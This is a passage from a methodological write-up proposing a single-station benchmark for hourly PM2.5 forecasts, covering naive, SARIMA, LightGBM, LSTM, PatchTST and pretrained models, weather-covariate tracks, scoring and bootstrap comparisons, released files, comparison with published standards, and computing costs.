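| SARIMA | Linear model with a 24-hour cycle | Lags, error terms, differencing |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | One model for all horizons, with the horizon as an input | Lags, tree size, number of trees, learning rate |
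| LSTM | 24 values at once | Input window, width, dropout, learning rate |
| Transformer (PatchTST) | 24 values at once | Input window, patch length, width, learning rate |
| Pretrained model | 24 values at once, zero-shot | Length of history |

The pretrained model's training data must end before 1 January 2025. Any model released before that date meets this requirement. For a later release, the developer's documentation must show when the data end. If it doesn't, the model can be included only as an unranked extra. This rule may exclude the strongest current models, which is another reason to repeat the test on newer readings.

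In track A, the models receive only past PM2.5 and calendar variables. Track B adds archived forecasts of temperature, humidity, wind, rain and mixing height from the last weather-model run published before midnight. SARIMA takes these forecasts as linear terms. The original PatchTST doesn't accept them, so the team feeds them into its final layer. The pretrained model enters track B only if it accepts covariates, and the three naive forecasts keep their track A scores.

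The difference between a model's track A and track B scores shows how much the weather forecasts helped it. If the weather archive starts only in 2022, every track B model trains on data from that year onward, and the team reruns track A on the same period to keep the comparison fair.

Because the benchmark includes only one model of each kind, its results can support a claim about LightGBM or PatchTST at this station, but not about tree-based models or transformers in general.

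### Choices fixed before the test

For each model with settings to tune, the team tries 20 random combinations per track and keeps the one with the lowest MAE on the 2024 data. If a model has fewer than 20 sensible combinations, the team tries them all. The team also records the best result after one and five trials. It then trains each network with five seeds and uses the average of the five runs as the network's official forecast.

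An hour counts towards the scores if the monitor recorded a valid value, even if model inputs were missing. Every model has to forecast every hour, so skipping difficult hours can't improve a model's score.

The primary measure in both tracks is MAE over all valid hours, and each model is scored on its forecast of the median. The secondary measure is RMSE, which uses forecasts of the mean. The team therefore fits the trees and networks twice, once on absolute error and once on squared error.

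The other secondary measure covers warnings, because the models may rank differently on polluted days, as they did for Gondal and colleagues. Above 691 µg/m³, frozen NeuralProphet had an MAE of 32, against about 51 for Prophet and SARIMAX, although it had the highest error over all hours. That result comes from only 158 hours in six weeks. The design scores warnings on all days with enough data, not just the polluted ones.

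The warning level is a daily mean of 25 µg/m³, and a day needs at least 18 valid hours to count. The forecast of the daily mean is the average of the 24 hourly mean forecasts. Suppose it is 21 µg/m³, so the day will exceed the level if the forecast is too low by more than 4 µg/m³. If the model's forecasts were too low by more than that on 60 of the 366 days in 2024, the estimated probability of exceeding the level is 60/366, or 16%. The service warns at 20% or more, so it issues no warning. This method is crude because errors are usually larger on polluted days, but it works for every model. A model that produces its own probabilities may use them if they scored better in 2024.

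For the formal comparison in each track, the team uses the 2024 results to choose the best of the naive forecasts and SARIMA, and the best of the four learned models. It then calculates the difference between the two forecasts' errors on each day of 2025 and uses a moving-block bootstrap with seven-day blocks to find a 97.5% interval. It uses 97.5% instead of the usual 95% because there are two tracks.

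The block length has to be fixed in advance because it can change the conclusion. In the 23-week Beijing test, the interval for NeuralProphet's improvement from bias correction excluded zero with three-week blocks but included it with four-week blocks.

A rough calculation shows what one test year can detect. Suppose the simple finalist has an MAE of 6.0 µg/m³, and the daily differences between the finalists have a standard deviation of 2.0 and a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next. Then 365 days carry about as much information as 197 independent ones, and the margin of error is

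$$2.24\times\frac{2.0}{\sqrt{197}} = 0.32\ \text{µg/m}^3$$

which is about 5% of the MAE. If the learned finalist's MAE is 5.4, the interval for its advantage runs from 0.28 to 0.92. The team can report that it was better, but if it had decided beforehand that only a gain of 5% (0.30 µg/m³) would justify changing models, the evidence falls just short.

Supporters of each view could write down their predictions before the test. A supporter of learned models might predict a gain of more than 5% in track B, while a defender of simple models might predict a smaller gain in track A. A sceptic might predict that the ranking will change at a second station, which the team could check by running the same protocol there.

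### The results page and the released files

The main results fit in one table, with errors in µg/m³.

| Entrant | MAE, track A | MAE, track B | Range over seeds, track B | RMSE, track B | Hits / misses / false alarms | Brier skill | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | | as A | none | as A | | | none |
| Seasonal naive | | as A | none | as A | | | none |
| Hour-and-month average | | as A | none | as A | | | |
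| SARIMA | | | none | | | | |
| LightGBM | | | none | | | | |
| LSTM | | | | | | | |
| PatchTST | | | | | | | |
| Pretrained model | | | none | | | | none |

Below the table, the page gives the number of scored hours and days, the intervals for the two planned comparisons, and the MAE for hours 1 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 24. The conclusion should be worded like "at this station in 2025, LightGBM with weather forecasts had an MAE 7% lower than SARIMA's", followed by the interval.

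The team releases these files with the results:

- the untouched download and a log of every value the audit changed
- the archived weather forecasts, or a script that retrieves the same runs
- the dated protocol
- the search ranges and the 2024 score of every trial
- the code, with seeds and software versions
- every entrant's forecast for every hour of 2025, alongside the observed values
- a script that turns those forecasts into the results table

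The forecasts are the most useful file for a reader who wants to try another error measure. The file contains about 114,000 numbers for the median and another 114,000 for the mean, and takes up only a few megabytes.

### Comparison with published standards

AirQualityBench divides the years the same way, with training on 2021 to 2023, validation on 2024 and testing on 2025. It leaves real gaps in the data and scores forecasts only against valid readings, in the providers' original units. Xu and colleagues kept the stations that had valid readings of at least one pollutant for more than half of the hours, about 35% of the candidates. These stations were still missing an average of 41% of their values, from 31% in Europe to 61% in Africa. Many of them would fail the single-station design's audit, which requires 75% valid hours, so the design's results would apply to well-maintained stations.

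AirQualityBench compares twelve neural networks but includes no naive, classical or pretrained model. For PM2.5 at 24 hours, the networks' MAEs ranged from 3.35 to 7.12, and without a naive score a reader can't tell how many of them beat a naive forecast. The benchmark's published rankings also contradict its error scores. For PM2.5 at 12 hours, they place DCRNN fourth and STGCN sixth, although STGCN had the lower MAE (3.36 against 3.44). Releasing forecasts and a scoring script makes such mistakes easy to find and correct.

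FAIRMODE, a European forum on air-quality modelling, has developed a standard test that compares forecasts with persistence. Vitali, Cuvelier and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A standardized methodology for the validation of air quality forecast applications (F-MQO)*. The test divides the forecast's RMSE by that of persistence, and a forecast passes if the ratio is 1 or less. Vitali and colleagues call this a necessary but not sufficient test of quality, and add measures for exceedances and air quality indices. FAIRMODE's *Quality control indicators for AQ forecasts (Work Group 3)*, updated in March 2026, still uses persistence as the benchmark.

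For PM2.5, the FAIRMODE test uses daily means, so the team could calculate the ratio from its hourly forecasts. However, the test adds an allowance for measurement uncertainty to the persistence forecast, and this uncertainty is about 30% for high PM2.5 readings. A forecast somewhat worse than persistence can therefore pass. The single-station design makes no such allowance because it is meant to rank models scored against the same imperfect monitor.

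*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) provides a reporting checklist for science based on machine learning. Nineteen researchers agreed on its 32 items, which cover eight areas from the study's goals to its limitations. Several items match parts of the design, including the treatment of impossible values, the tuning of each model, the choice of baselines and a script that reproduces all the results. The checklist is meant for many fields, so it has no items on forecast origins, refitting or archived weather forecasts. Researchers could complete it and still run ARIMA from a single origin, unless a reviewer questioned whether the baselines were appropriate.

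Kapoor and colleagues also give evidence for releasing files at publication. They cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, in which 93% did not share it. Two editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Checklists may help. The share of papers submitted with code and data to a leading machine-learning conference rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% after the organisers introduced a checklist, though other changes in the field could explain part of that rise.

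A recent review suggests that many pollution studies would have trouble meeting such standards. Mahawar, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction accuracy of available early warning systems for air pollution*, found 14 eligible studies from India, Bangladesh and Thailand and rated them with PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction models. Because the tool was designed for healthcare, they applied its questions about patients to stations and sampling periods, and skipped those with no equivalent. Ten studies had a high overall risk of bias, two moderate and two low-to-moderate. The main problems were in the analysis, such as a lack of testing on outside data, poor handling of missing data and too little protection against overfitting.

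In their review, Mahawar and colleagues report that hybrid deep-learning models had the lowest errors, but the studies behind this finding had a high risk of bias. One network for Indian cities had an RMSE of 0.84 µg/m³, and another for Delhi had an R² of up to 0.998. For both studies, the review lists competing models with an MAE above their RMSE, which is impossible for the same forecasts. The mistake could be in the studies or in the review's copying of their figures. In a Bangkok study, linear regression had lower errors than a neural network, with RMSEs of 8.68 to 14.43 against 9.92 to 15.27 over horizons from three hours to seven days.

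Naive forecasts were also rare. Only one of the 13 air pollution studies lists persistence among its models, and its regression reduced the RMSE by 15%. The fourteenth study forecast annual greenhouse-gas emissions, so its low-to-moderate rating is not evidence about the quality of pollution forecasting.

The single-station design would avoid most of the analysis faults the reviewers found, but it would still lack a test on outside data. Running the fixed protocol at a second station would provide that test.

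### Costs and what to drop first

The two networks need 80 training runs for the search and 480 for the monthly refits, with five seeds, two tracks and two training losses. Gondal and colleagues took about three minutes to fit NeuralProphet to a record of similar length on a laptop processor. At that speed, the 560 runs would take about 28 hours. Their NeuralProphet had no hidden layers, so an LSTM or a transformer could easily take ten times as long without a graphics card. SARIMA would need 64 fits, which would take about two hours at the speed Gondal and colleagues report for SARIMAX.

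Staff time will probably cost more than computing. Someone has to ask the operator about instrument changes, find weather forecasts as they were issued, and check every baseline for faults, and a better computer won't speed up these tasks.

A small team could drop parts of the design in this order. The last column shows the remaining network runs, at three minutes each.

| Drop | What the team loses | Network runs | Hours |
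|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 560 | 28 |
| Separate fits on squared error | A fair ranking by RMSE | 320 | 16 |
| One of the two networks | Any result for that network | 160 | 8 |
| Eight of the twelve refits | Faster adjustment to changes during the year | 80 | 4 |

The weather track should be dropped only after these, because it tests the strongest argument for learned models. Dropping it would save the work of building the weather archive, but the conclusion would cover only forecasts based on past pollution. The audit, the naive forecasts and the SARIMA updates at every origin take little computing time, and without them the remaining scores would be hard to trust.
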